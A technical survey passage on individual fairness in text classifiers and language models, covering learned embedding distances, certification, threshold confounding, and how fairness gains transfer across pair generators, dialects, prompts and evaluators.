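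Satisfying several panels at once can require much larger score changes than satisfying any one of them. In an example from Shah, four individuals have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Suppose they are comments, and one panel wants the first two to score within 1/6 of each other, and likewise the last two. Another panel wants the same for the middle two. Moving scores by 1/12 is enough to satisfy either panel alone. Satisfying both panels limits the gap between the lowest and highest scores to 3 × 1/6 = 1/2, so at least one of those two scores must move by at least 1/4, three times as far. With n comments, this factor can reach n − 1.

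The operator still has to choose whom to ask. Dorner and colleagues caution against using their labels directly in high-stakes moderation, because their raters all lived in the United States and were neither direct stakeholders nor experts on hate speech or discrimination law. Replacing people with a language model would not avoid the problem, since GPT-5.6-Luna had trouble judging which of two phrases was more harmful. Ilvento leaves open whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of the raters, but proposes learning a separate metric from each rater and merging the metrics afterwards. Similarly, an operator who stores every answer about a pair separately can later add raters from the groups that the comments mention, drop outdated judgments, and check which constraints depend on a particular panel.

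## Measuring similarity as a distance between embeddings

A list of judged pairs gives no rule for new comments and doesn't measure how similar two comments are. A distance between embeddings does both, because it can be computed for any two texts that a model can embed, and a larger distance can allow a larger gap between the outputs for those texts.

The ordinary distance between two embeddings is a poor measure of similarity because it includes differences that should not count. The embeddings of the Muslim and Christian versions of the party complaint may be further apart than those of two comments about Muslims that should get opposite verdicts. The usual remedy is to find the directions in which embeddings move when only the group changes, and leave those directions out of the distance.

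### Removing the directions that should not count

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, start from a simple model of how an embedding x arises:

x = A u + B v + e.

Here u stands for the features that should not matter, such as the group mentioned, v for the features that should, and e for noise. The matrices A and B convert these features into movements of the embedding. Nobody observes u or v directly, but people can collect groups of texts that ought to count as equal, such as one comment with several different identity words. Within each group v hardly changes, which makes it possible to estimate the directions in A:

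1. Embed every text in each group.
2. Subtract the group's average embedding from each member. This nearly cancels B v and leaves the variation due to u, plus noise.
3. Stack the results as the rows of one matrix and apply singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much of the variation they account for.
4. Keep the first k directions and let P be the matrix that projects any vector onto the space they span.

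The distance is then

d(x, x′) = (x − x′)ᵀ (I − P) (x − x′),

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by I − P deletes the part of the difference that lies along the k directions, and the formula gives the squared length of what remains. It is a special case of the Mahalanobis distance, which gives different weights to different directions. Here the removed directions have weight 0 and the others have weight 1.

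Some papers use the squared distance and others take its square root, which matters if the distance is to serve in a Lipschitz condition. Two embeddings that are one unit apart before squaring can be joined by ten steps of 0.1. Each step has a squared length of 0.01, so the ten bounds on the change in the classifier's output add up to only 0.1, and smaller steps would bring the total arbitrarily close to zero. A classifier that obeyed the squared version at every point of the space would therefore have to be constant. Taking the square root avoids this, because the bounds then add up to 1 however small the steps are.

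### A two-dimensional example

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, and swapping the names of two religions in a comment changes only the first. The metric should ignore that coordinate, so two comments whose embeddings differ by (a, b) are a distance of b² apart. A swap that moves the embedding by (5, 0) gives a distance of 0, and a fair classifier must give both versions the same score.

Now suppose that an indirect cue, such as "mosque" in place of "church", moves the embedding by (3, 1). The distance between the two comments is 1, much less than the 10 it would be without the projection. But because it isn't zero, the classifier may still score the comments differently. The distance ignores only the kinds of change that appeared in the examples used to define it.

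Adding the cue to the examples helps only to a limited extent. If the examples contain each change once and the method still removes a single direction, that direction tilts slightly towards the cue. The cue's distance falls from 1 to 0.53, but the swap's rises from 0 to 0.20. Removing two directions brings every distance to zero, because the plane has only two dimensions. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so many more remain after the removal, but each removed direction may still carry information that the classifier needs.

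The projection also applies to every text, whatever the context. If changing a compliment into an insult moves the embedding along the first axis, that change adds no distance either. A metric built from harmless swaps of "gay" and "straight" will therefore probably mishandle asymmetric counterfactuals, for example by placing "That's so gay" close to "That's so straight".

Collecting more examples may not correct a metric learned from examples that also differ in relevant ways. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, bound the error in I − P by the sum of two terms. One shrinks as the number of examples grows. The other, b = 1/(r − 1), doesn't depend on the number of examples. Here r is the ratio of the variance from irrelevant features, in their weakest direction, to the variance from everything else, in its strongest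 direction. If r is 5, b is 0.25. If r is 2, b is 1 and the bound is uninformative, because two projections of this kind never differ by more than 1. Rewrites that change the content as well as the group are therefore risky examples to learn a metric from. Plain word swaps are safer because they preserve the content more often.

### Names in sentiment analysis

Yurochkin and colleagues used such a distance in a training method called sensitive subspace robustness (SenSR). For each training example, SenSR searches the embedding space for a point that is close to the example under this distance but where the classifier does badly. It then trains the classifier to give the right label there too.

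They tested it on a classifier that labels words as positive ("smart") or negative ("anxiety"). Such a classifier might summarise customer reviews, where a person's name should not affect the score. They compared 49 names typical of white Americans with 45 typical of African Americans, then regrouped the same 94 names by gender. Each gap in the table is a difference in average log-odds of "positive". The last column compares "Let's go get Italian food" with "Let's go get Mexican food".

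| Training method | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Projection only | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR, metric from 11,000 baby names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, metric from the 94 test names | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

A race gap of 7.01 means the odds of a positive label were typically about 1,100 times as high for the white names. With SenSR and the baby names, this ratio fell to about 1.35. Only 32 of the baby names were also test names, so most of the improvement carried over to names outside the examples.

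Deleting these directions from the input and training as usual ("projection only") helped less than SenSR. It prevents the classifier from using those directions, but names differ in other directions too. SenSR also trains on points a short distance away, which probably explains its smaller gaps.

The last row shows the effect of examples that are too narrow. Yurochkin and colleagues removed the space spanned by the 94 test names, so any two of those names were at distance zero. The race and gender gaps nearly vanished, but the cuisine gap was almost five times as large as with the baby names. They call this fairness over-fitting and warn that expert knowledge can be too specific. A single pair of sentences is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the two-dimensional example.

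### Learning from groups or from judgments

Mukherjee and colleagues named the procedure above FACE (factor analysis of comparable embeddings) and added a second method, EXPLORE, which learns from yes-or-no judgments about whether two texts are comparable. EXPLORE models the probability of a "yes" as 2/(1 + eᵈ), where d is the distance between the texts. This probability is 1 at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1 and 0.09 at distance 3. In place of I − P, EXPLORE uses the matrix that makes the collected judgments most likely. Crowdworkers' labels would suit this method, since it learns both from pairs that should be treated alike and from pairs that need not be.

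Mukherjee and colleagues recommend FACE when people can supply groups whose members differ only in irrelevant ways, because it makes fuller use of large groups. They recommend EXPLORE when the judgments are noisy or people disagree. In their test, they gave FACE 1,200 popular baby names as a single group of comparable words. For EXPLORE, they labeled 50,000 pairs of these names as comparable and 50,000 pairs of a positive and a negative word as not comparable. Nobody judged the pairs one by one, so the test did not involve any disagreement between people.

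Another test measured associations between sets of words, such as whether European-American names lie closer to pleasant words than African-American names do. Seven of the ten associations were unfair, and all seven were statistically significant under the ordinary distance. EXPLORE removed five of the seven, as did FACE with 50 directions. Both methods kept the three harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones.

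"Removed" here means that the association was no longer significant at the 5% level, though some removed associations were still sizeable. With FACE, the effect size for the link between male names and careers, and female names and family, fell from 1.69 to 0.53, which narrowly missed significance. Using more directions did not consistently remove more associations. FACE removed four associations with 3 directions, three with 10 and five with 50.

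No version removed the association of mathematics with male terms and the arts with female terms. Its effect size was 1.50 with the ordinary distance, 1.34 with EXPLORE and 1.16 with FACE using 50 directions. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest adding gendered words to the examples, which were all names. With 50 directions, FACE strengthened the association of youth with pleasant words from 1.00 to 1.16. Baby names are probably also less uniform than the method requires. If the list includes names like Joy and Faith, some of the variation among the names reflects their meaning, and removing it discards information about sentiment.

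### Toxicity and occupation

*SenSeI* applied the same kind of distance to whole texts. Its training method resembles SenSR's, but it searches for the nearby point where the classifier's output differs most from its output for the original, and penalises that difference directly. An operator can therefore adjust the weight on fairness separately from the weight on accuracy. SenSeI can also search around any comment, including those with no listed word, for which CLP cannot make the swapped copy it needs.

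The toxicity experiment used 768-dimensional BERT embeddings. In each of ten runs, the researchers drew 25 of the usual 50 identity terms at random, swapped them into the training comments and removed the 25 main directions in which the resulting embeddings differed. CLP trained on swaps between the same 25 terms. A test comment counted as consistent only if all 50 versions received the same verdict, which is much stricter than counting pairs. For occupation prediction, the researchers used 400,000 online biographies and built the metric by swapping male and female pronouns.

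| Training method | Toxicity: balanced accuracy | Toxicity: consistent comments | Occupation: balanced accuracy | Occupation: consistent biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.7% | 62.1% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| CLP | 79.5% | 76.3% | 84.1% | 97.4% |
| SenSR | 79.4% | 72.9% | 84.2% | 97.6% |
| SenSeI | 79.1% | 77.3% | 84.3% | 97.7% |

The toxicity test is nearly the same as the examples used to build the metric, since both consist of identity-term swaps. Half of the 50 test terms were new in each run, but *SenSeI* gives no separate score for them. A comment that passes the strict measure is consistent on all 50 terms, including the 25 unseen ones, so at least 77.3% of comments were consistent on the unseen terms, compared with at least 62.1% under ordinary training. But the ordinary classifier may have failed mainly on the other 25 terms, so these figures don't show how much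 of the 15-point gain extended to the unseen ones.

The results also give little reason to prefer a distance to a list. SenSeI beat CLP by one percentage point, but the reported uncertainty for each exceeded four points. The toxicity experiment made no use of a distance's ability to express degrees of similarity. The researchers set the permitted distance to zero, so the search could move an embedding only along the removed directions. In effect, the metric only separated allowed movements from forbidden ones, much as a list separates pairs that should be treated alike from all others.

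The occupation experiment allowed small distances, and its test was somewhat broader than its examples because it exchanged titles and first names as well as pronouns. All three fairness methods reached about 97.5% on this test without losing accuracy. SenSeI also reduced the typical gap between men and women in the share of correctly identified occupations from 12.0 to 8.6 percentage points. CLP again did almost as well using plain swaps.

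### What a certificate guarantees

Tests like these examine a sample of inputs, whereas certification limits the output gap for every pair of inputs within a chosen distance, including unseen inputs. In *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022) fix a distance ε and look for the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| among all pairs with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. They enclose each curved function in the network between straight-line segments. This turns the search into a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, which standard software can solve or at least bound. If the bound is 0.04, the outputs for any two inputs within ε of each other differ by at most 0.04.

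The method slightly overestimates the gap, so its guarantee remains valid, but a high bound is only a warning and does not prove that an unfair pair exists. For networks trained without the sensitive columns, the bound already exceeded 0.5 at a distance of 0.25, so it could not rule out opposite verdicts for two similar people.

The guarantee is useful only if the distance correctly reflects which inputs should be treated alike. In the two-dimensional example, a certificate for ε = 0.5 covers the swap between religions, at distance 0, but not replacing "church" with "mosque", at distance 1. A classifier could therefore be certified and still penalize every comment that mentions a mosque. Conversely, if the metric wrongly places an insult next to a harmless remark, a certified classifier treats the two alike.

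Benussi and colleagues worked with tables of personal data, such as income and credit records, and with networks of up to a few thousand neurons. Training for certified fairness took about three hours on average, even for networks with at most two hidden layers of 64 units. Language models are far larger, so a more realistic use for text would be to certify a small classifier on top of a fixed embedding. The guarantee would then also depend on that embedding.

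### When a model sets its own tolerance

A distance also needs a scale. Doubling every number in an embedding doubles ordinary distances and quadruples squared ones, without changing what the texts mean. This is a problem when researchers compare several models and derive each model's tolerance from its own representation. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, which introduced the ReLiF framework in June 2026, calls this threshold confounding.

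The framework measures a violation as the amount by which an output gap exceeds the tolerance, or zero if it does not. Two models can have the same gap of 0.30 on the same pair but different violations. If the first has a tolerance of 0.10, its violation is 0.20. If the second has a tolerance of 0.25 because it spreads its representations further apart, its violation is 0.05. The second model then looks four times as fair, although the output gaps are equal.

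Setting a separate tolerance for each training method can change how the methods rank. On MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, the separate tolerances for four methods ranged from 0.275 to 0.416. On eICU, another hospital database, switching to one shared tolerance moved a method called CATS from last of seven to first. CATS led the next method by only 0.0066, which equals its own standard deviation over three runs, so the result shows that the old ranking was unreliable but doesn't establish that CATS is best.

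The proposed remedy is to use a reference model to choose one tolerance for every method. On MIMIC-III the shared tolerance was 0.275, the value that ReLiF's own training method had produced. This could have favoured ReLiF's method, but another method, GradNorm, had the smallest violations at every tolerance tried between 0.15 and 0.45.

This evidence comes from clinical records and a vision dataset of indoor scenes, not from text. The audit also draws inputs at random and compares a model's score for one task with its score for another, such as one patient's risk of death with another's predicted length of stay, so it does not test whether similar patients receive similar predictions. The arithmetic of the tolerance applies to any model, but the size of the effect on toxicity classifiers or chatbots is unknown. Researchers who compare text models can avoid the problem by measuring every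 distance with the same frozen embedding model. The toxicity experiment in *SenSeI* did this by using the same BERT embeddings for all four methods. It also evaluated the methods on swapped comments rather than on distances.

### Where recent distances come from

*Metric-Fair Prompting* (December 2025) uses embeddings to pair similar questions in a language model's prompt. It embeds 1,273 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam dataset with Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, and pairs each with the question that has the highest cosine similarity to it. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, then answers both questions together. The prompt instructs it to give similar scores to similar cases and to rely on clinical features, not sensitive attributes.

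Accuracy rose from 68% to 84%, but this does not measure fairness. The experiment did not change a patient's race or gender to see whether the answer changed. The Lipschitz condition appears only as an instruction, and the procedure never computes scores and checks them against distances. Compared with the single-question setup, the model is also given a related question, extracts key features, and gets another attempt when its two answers to a question disagree. Any of these might explain the gain without the fairness instruction.

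The distance comes from a general-purpose embedding with no directions removed, so it counts every difference that affects the embedding, whether or not it is clinically relevant. In the closest pair, with a similarity of 0.96, both patients had liver damage after surgery under anaesthesia, and the same answer was correct for both. One was 43 and had been in Haiti, and the other was 48 and had been in Guatemala. But two questions could be just as close and differ in one decisive laboratory value. The third of the top pairs listed had a similarity of only 0.83. If these are the closest pairs in the dataset, most questions were paired with a less similar one, and an instruction to answer both consistently could do harm.

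Zhao and Ng (October 2026) use a local version of the condition that compares each prediction with an average over its neighbours. They measure similarity by the ordinary distance in a standardised feature space, count points within a cut-off as neighbours, and give closer ones more weight. They acknowledge that the result depends on these choices and examine how it changes with the cut-off.

A comment with no neighbours gets an unfairness score of zero because there is nothing to compare it with. Suppose that 40 of 100 comments have no neighbours and that 12 of the other 60 get inconsistent predictions. The violation rate is then 12% overall but 20% among the comments the method can assess. In moderation, comments about rarely mentioned groups or in an uncommon dialect seem the most likely to lack neighbours, so the method could overlook the people an auditor most wants to protect. Zhao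 and Ng therefore report coverage separately. The score also depends on which other comments are in the dataset, so the same prediction can look consistent in one sample and anomalous in another.

Zhao and Ng tested their method on tabular data about income, reoffending, salaries and survival, not on text. On the income data, SenSeI had a balanced accuracy of 71.0%, and 19.4% of people had a deviation above 0.005. Zhao and Ng's two versions reached about 73.6%, with 18.1% and 17.7% of people above that threshold. This comparison uses their own measure of fairness, which their method minimises directly and SenSeI does not. Average differences between neighbouring pairs also fell as they increased the fairness penalty, so the improvement did not come only from deviations cancelling out.

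An operator can test a distance before training with it, for example on the 500 randomly chosen pairs that Dorner and colleagues had five people judge. If the distance is sound, pairs that people want treated alike should mostly be closer together than the others. The operator can then repeat the test with cues that were not used to build the metric, such as "mosque" and "church" for a metric built from the names of religions. If those pairs are far apart, the metric needs a wider range of examples before it can support any claim about fairness towards religious groups.

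## Testing whether a fairness gain holds on other sets of pairs

A classifier that gives the same output for both members of every pair in its constraint set may have learned to handle only that kind of pair. Testing on new pairs from the same generator will not reveal this, because new swaps of "Muslim" and "Christian" look much like the old ones. Dorner and colleagues therefore trained one toxicity classifier per constraint set and tested each on every set.

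The experiment used four sets of pairs, all the same size: swaps between the 50 identity terms, swaps from the longer HolisticBias list, style transfer pairs, and the full pool. The full pool is 42.5% swaps from the longer list, 42.5% style transfer pairs and 15% GPT-3 rewrites. All the classifiers were RoBERTa models trained on Civil Comments, most of them with the CLP penalty at a weight λ of 5 or 125. For comparison, some classifiers had no penalty and instead masked every word on a list. The test pairs came from comments held back from training.

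| Training | Balanced accuracy | 50-term swaps | Longer-list swaps | Style transfer | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs | 88.4 | 78.4 | 81.3 | 76.7 | 78.5 |
| Masking, 50 terms | 87.0 | 99.8 | 88.4 | 84.7 | 85.9 |
| Masking, longer list | 86.1 | 91.4 | 99.3 | 89.0 | 92.8 |
| Masking, both lists | 86.2 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 89.3 | 92.8 |
| 50-term swaps, λ = 5 | 87.0 | 98.3 | 89.1 | 86.3 | 87.3 |
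| Longer-list swaps, λ = 5 | 87.2 | 93.1 | 98.2 | 90.5 | 92.9 |
| Style transfer, λ = 5 | 85.9 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| Full pool, λ = 5 | 85.0 | 95.5 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 95.7 |
| 50-term swaps, λ = 125 | 82.5 | 98.3 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 92.1 |
| Longer-list swaps, λ = 125 | 81.8 | 95.9 | 98.6 | 92.5 | 94.7 |
| Style transfer, λ = 125 | 80.3 | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| Full pool, λ = 125 | 79.3 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.4 |

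The last four columns give pair consistency in percent, averaged over five training runs. Each row shows how far training on one kind of pair carries over to the others. With λ = 5, training on 50-term swaps raised consistency on those swaps from 78.4% to 98.3%, but raised it on style transfer pairs only from 76.7% to 86.3%. Training on style transfer pairs gave 95.4% consistency on style transfer pairs, and 95.3% and 97.1% on the two kinds of swap.

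A column shows which training works best for one kind of test pair. On style transfer pairs, only classifiers trained on such pairs scored above 92.5%, whatever the penalty. Masking both word lists brought both kinds of swap above 99% but reached only 89.3% on style transfer pairs. Masking hides every listed word from the classifier, so the remaining disagreements must come from other words that the rewrites changed.

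### The share of inconsistency removed

The untreated classifier's consistency differs between sets of pairs, so it helps to compare gains by the share of inconsistency that training removed. If consistency rises from b% to c%, this share is (c − b) / (100 − b). Training on 50-term swaps removed 19.9 / 21.6, or 92%, of the inconsistency on those swaps, and 9.6 / 23.3, or 41%, of the inconsistency on style transfer pairs. Training on style transfer pairs removed 78% of the inconsistency on 50-term swaps.

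| Training set (λ = 5) | 50-term swaps | Longer-list swaps | Style transfer | GPT-3 rewrites (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-term swaps | 92% | 42% | 41% | 38% |
| Longer-list swaps | 68% | 90% | 59% | 37% |
| Style transfer | 78% | 84% | 80% | 64% |
| Full pool | 79% | 88% | 78% | 67% |

Dorner and colleagues give no separate results for GPT-3 pairs, but their other figures allow an estimate. The test pool has the same proportions as the training pool, so consistency on the full pool should be about 0.425 times the longer-list figure, plus 0.425 times the style transfer figure, plus 0.15 times the GPT-3 figure, g. For the classifier trained on style transfer, 95.5 = 0.425 × (97.1 + 95.4) + 0.15g, so g ≈ 91%. The same method gives about 76% for the untreated classifier. Small errors in the published figures can grow nearly sevenfold in this calculation, so the estimates could be off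 by a few points.

The last column is the most demanding test, because only the full-pool classifier had trained on any GPT-3 pairs. The longer word list did much better than the short one on style transfer, but has no visible advantage here. Style transfer training still does well, nearly matching training on the full pool. The test is not completely independent of the word lists, because about a third of the GPT-3 pairs are swaps that GPT-3 had repaired.

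### Why the transfer is lopsided

The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, so the explanations here are conjectures. One is that style transfer pairs include plain swaps as a special case, because some rewrites change only the identity word while others also change words that depend on it. A classifier trained on rewrites would then have seen pairs similar to most swaps, but one trained on swaps would not have seen the rewrites that change other words too.

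A less welcome explanation is that style transfer damages the content more often than swaps do, as the crowdworkers' answers indicated. A classifier has to ignore differences that may matter in order to treat a damaged pair alike, and ignoring more of the text will make it more consistent on every set. Balanced accuracy was lower with style transfer (85.9%) than with 50-term swaps (87.0%), which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

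Differences in filtering may also help explain why style transfer training carried over better to the longer list than to the 50-term list. Dorner and colleagues discarded failed transfers from the longer-list and style transfer pairs but did not filter the 50-term pairs.

Training only on style transfer pairs in which only details related to the group change could separate the first two explanations. If the fairness gain still carried over to other sets of pairs just as well, damage to the content could not be the main reason.

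### How much consistency comes from a blunter classifier

Balanced accuracy fell from 88.4% to between 85.0% and 87.2% at λ = 5, and to around 80% at λ = 125. A constant classifier is perfectly consistent, so some of the gain in consistency could come from the classifier making fewer distinctions.

Ignoring the classifier's scores on randomly chosen comments would improve consistency much less than style transfer training does, for the same loss of balanced accuracy. Suppose an operator takes the untreated classifier, picks 6.5% of comments at random, and keeps each of them and all its variants regardless of the score. Balanced accuracy falls to 85.9%, the same as with style transfer training, but consistency on style transfer pairs rises only from 76.7% to 78.2%, compared with 95.4% after training.

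Bluntness towards comments about particular groups is harder to rule out, because it may not show up in overall accuracy. With the full pool at λ = 5, the largest gap between any two groups in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 13.6 to 56.3 percentage points. The lower of those two shares can be at most 43.7%, so the classifier missed more than half of the toxic comments about that group. Some of the 15 groups probably appear in few toxic comments, which would make the largest gap unreliable. However, the largest gap in the share of harmless comments left up fell from 54.3 to 22.0 points.

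The classifier trained on 50-term swaps was almost perfectly consistent on those swaps, but it treated groups in ordinary comments about as unevenly as a classifier trained without any pairs. Its average gap was 20.3 points for harmless comments, compared with 20.9 without pairs, and 5.4 points for toxic comments, compared with 5.8. Training with the longer list narrowed the gap for harmless comments to 10.8 points but widened the gap for toxic comments to 11.2.

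The effect of the pairs is clearer when the classifiers being compared have similar accuracy. Raising λ from 5 to 125 on the 50-term swaps improved consistency on style transfer pairs from 86.3% to 90.9%, but lowered balanced accuracy by 4.5 points. Switching to the longer list at λ = 5 raised consistency to 90.5% without lowering balanced accuracy. An operator who looked only at the 50-term swaps would have missed both improvements, because consistency on those swaps was 98.3% at either weight.

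Reporting how many comments in the test pairs the classifier removes also helps. If it removed a share p of comments at random, the two verdicts in a pair would agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), which is 82% when p is 10% and 96% when p is 2%. So when consistency rises and removals drop steeply, evaluators need to check that the classifier still catches abuse.

### Pairs that people approved

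Which training set looks best can depend on the test set. The next table adds two sets of pairs that most raters thought should be treated alike. One comes from T, the 500 pairs drawn at random from the pool, of which raters approved 394. The other comes from the first crowdworker study.

| Training set (λ = 5) | Style transfer | Full pool | Approved pairs in T | Approved pairs, first study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
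| No pairs | 76.7 | 78.5 | 82.1 | 84.7 |
| 50-term swaps | 86.3 | 87.3 | 92.8 | 95.2 |
| Longer-list swaps | 90.5 | 92.9 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| Full pool | 94.9 | 95.7 | 96.5 | 97.0 |

Training on the full pool beats training on the longer list by 4.4 points on style transfer pairs, but by only 0.7 points on the approved pairs in T. The smaller lead amounts to about three pairs out of 394, well within the uncertainty over training runs. It may also be inflated, because Dorner and colleagues describe T as a random selection from the pool. If that description is accurate, the classifier was trained on some of the pairs in T.

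A rough calculation suggests that about four fifths of the full pool's 2.8-point lead on the whole pool comes from pairs that raters said need not be treated alike. Given the share of T that raters approved, consistency on the whole pool should be about 0.788 times the figure for approved pairs plus 0.212 times the figure for rejected ones. This puts consistency on rejected pairs at about 82% for the longer list and 93% for the full pool. The split is uncertain because the figures come from separate training runs and have wide margins of error. Consistency on rejected pairs is not a benefit, and it may mean that the classifier no longer responds to differences that matter.

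For this task, an operator could reasonably prefer the longer word list, which is cheaper and had a balanced accuracy of 87.2% in these runs, compared with 85.9% for the full pool. The 50-term list is harder to defend because it trailed the longer list by 3.0 points on T. The gap was only 0.6 points on the first study's pairs, but a third of those pairs came from the 50-term list itself.

These results cover one task, one dataset and one model family. The test pairs came from the same generators as the training pairs, so even the approved pairs contain only the kinds of change that these generators make. The pairs include no dialects and no names that suggest a group without stating it.

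### Single ratings and side-by-side comparisons

A gain can also disappear when only the presentation of the pairs changes. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), each paired with a crowdworker's version in Standard American English. Three language models released in 2024 rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, first with one tweet per prompt and then with both versions in the same prompt.

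The AAVE versions already did worse on nearly every trait when the models rated each version alone, and the gap usually grew when the models were given both versions together. Kondapally and colleagues measured the gap as the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By this measure, it grew by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. Naming the dialects widened many of the side-by-side gaps further. But the printed template for that test always puts the standard version first, so the order may have contributed.

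They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give the AAVE and standard versions of each tweet the score it had originally given the standard version. The gap shrank for half the traits when the model rated tweets singly, but the improvement was less reliable when it rated the two versions side by side. The paper's sections disagree about which traits improved, so only the overall pattern is safe to use. Even that pattern is uncertain, because the analysis leaves out refusals, so the figures before and after fine-tuning may cover different tweets. When tweets were shown singly, the refusal rate fell from 42% to about 5% for AAVE tweets and from 39% to about 3% for standard ones.

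The two tests differ partly because a single rating is a function f of one text, while the output of a side-by-side comparison depends on both texts. Fine-tuning pushes f(x) towards f(x′), but even exactly equal ratings do not determine the output of the comparison. If an employer uses a model to rank applicants against one another, an audit of single ratings therefore tests the wrong thing. The audit should show the model both texts together, in both orders.

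### Debiasing prompts on other models

Many users cannot retrain a model and rely on instructions instead. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested such instructions on four older models with WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. The model must identify which person the pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female, then averaged the absolute differences.

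For Llama 3 8B, the average was 27.8% without debiasing. A plain debiasing instruction lowered it to 25.8%, while two methods that prompt the model to reconsider its answer raised it to about 29%. A method that first replaces the gendered terms with neutral placeholders lowered it to 5.7%. Adding a sentence that reverses the stereotype, such as one in which most flutists are men, lowered it to 9.3%.

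Sivakumar and colleagues compared models by correlating each model's biases across occupations before prompting, measured from its next-word probabilities, with its biases in the prompted task. A correlation near 1 means that occupations lean the same way in both settings.

| Model | No debiasing | Neutral placeholders | Reversed stereotype ("all") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.98 | 0.69 | −0.62 |
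| Llama 3 70B | 0.94 | 0.88 | −0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.56 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The placeholder method, the best one on Llama 3 8B, barely changed the pattern on the other three models. The reversed stereotype had almost no effect on Falcon. On Llama 3 70B it reversed the pattern, so the model now favours men as flutists, which is still a bias.

A weakness of the correlation as a measure of debiasing is that it depends on the pattern of the biases, not their size. If three occupations have biases of 40, 20 and −30 points and a prompt reduces them to 4, 2 and −3, the correlation is still 1, even though the prompt removes nine tenths of the bias. High values in the table therefore show that a change of pattern seen on one model cannot be assumed for another, but they do not prove that a method failed to reduce bias.

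A fairness gain can also depend on how the prompt is worded. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) compared methods across several ways of stating a user's identity, such as "I am a person of [group]" and "You are talking to [a person of that group]". The results of prompt-based debiasing varied much more across wordings than those of the paper's own method, which controls the influence of identity in the query itself. Results can also differ between answer formats. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, a penalty on differences in next-word probabilities did well on multiple-choice benchmarks but lagged behind on open-ended answers.

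### When the target improves and another measure worsens

In these cases a gain shrank or vanished on another test, but it can also turn into a loss. Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, studied messages about climate change that language models had written for different audiences. The study used 660 pairs that differed in the audience's gender and 1,980 that differed in its age. The target was a persuasion index, calculated as the sum of an agency score, a certainty score and one tenth of a score for commands. By this measure, a model is fair if its messages to both audiences have similar index values.

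Rule-based edits to the wording cut the average gap in the index from 0.727 to 0.309 for gender and from 0.744 to 0.298 for age. Two language models that had played no part in the editing then rated how differently the messages in each pair were framed, including their warmth, on a scale from 0 to 3. Both rated the edited pairs as more different than the originals, by 0.04 to 0.06 points. These increases are small, and Islam does not claim that readers would notice them, but they appeared with both evaluators and for both gender and age pairs. Ratings also rose with two other editing methods that targeted the index.

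Islam also explains why the score used to select edits cannot serve as the test. If a system keeps only the rewrites that a judge model scores as fairer, that judge's average score must improve, even if its scores are mostly noise. Suppose ten rewrites are no fairer than their originals, but random error leads the judge to score four of them as fairer. Keeping only those four produces an apparent gain even though fairness hasn't improved. A second evaluator's scores are not guaranteed to show this gain, because its errors are at least partly different.

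Even then, ratings from different evaluators are not interchangeable. One of the two evaluators rated the same material up to 0.78 points higher than the other did, a gap far larger than any effect under study. Comparisons are safe only when the same evaluator rates both versions of a pair with the same prompt.

### Holding out a generator

The usual practice of holding back some examples tests whether a classifier has memorised its pairs. To test whether it has learned a more general rule, an operator also has to hold back a way of making pairs. For a toxicity classifier, the procedure could run as follows:

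1. Divide the original comments into training and test comments before making any pairs, so that no comment appears on both sides in different versions.
2. Choose at least three generators that make different kinds of error, such as word swaps, style transfer and human rewriting. Swaps that a language model has repaired do not count as separate from plain swaps.
3. Leave one generator out completely. Its pairs must not influence the training, the penalty weight, the removal threshold or the choice between models. Then repeat the procedure with each of the others left out in turn.
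4. Ask people to judge a sample of the held-out pairs, and report consistency on approved and rejected pairs separately. With 500 approved pairs and a consistency of 95%, the sampling error alone is about two percentage points either way, so a one-point lead needs a larger sample.
5. Compare each classifier with the untreated one at the same balanced accuracy, for example by moving the untreated classifier's threshold. Report the share of comments removed and, for every group, the shares of toxic comments caught and harmless comments left up.
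6. Calculate the share of inconsistency removed on the training generators and on the held-out one, with the variation over several training runs. If the shares are 92% and 41%, as for 50-term swaps and style transfer, the claim of fairness should cover only the first kind of pair.

For a language model, the held-out test should also vary the wording of the prompt, the answer format, and whether the model sees one text or two, since any of these may change in use. A debiasing prompt needs a new test on every model it will be used with. If another model scores the answers, at least one evaluator should have had no part in training or selection.

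## Auditing chatbots: the choice of identity cue and of a baseline

An auditor testing a chatbot usually has to add an identity cue, the part of the prompt that signals the user's group. People seldom mention their group when they ask a question such as whether to see a doctor. By contrast, a comment about Muslims given to a toxicity classifier already names the group, so the auditor can change it by editing a word. Two versions of a chatbot question with different cues form a constraint pair if the user's group is irrelevant to the question.

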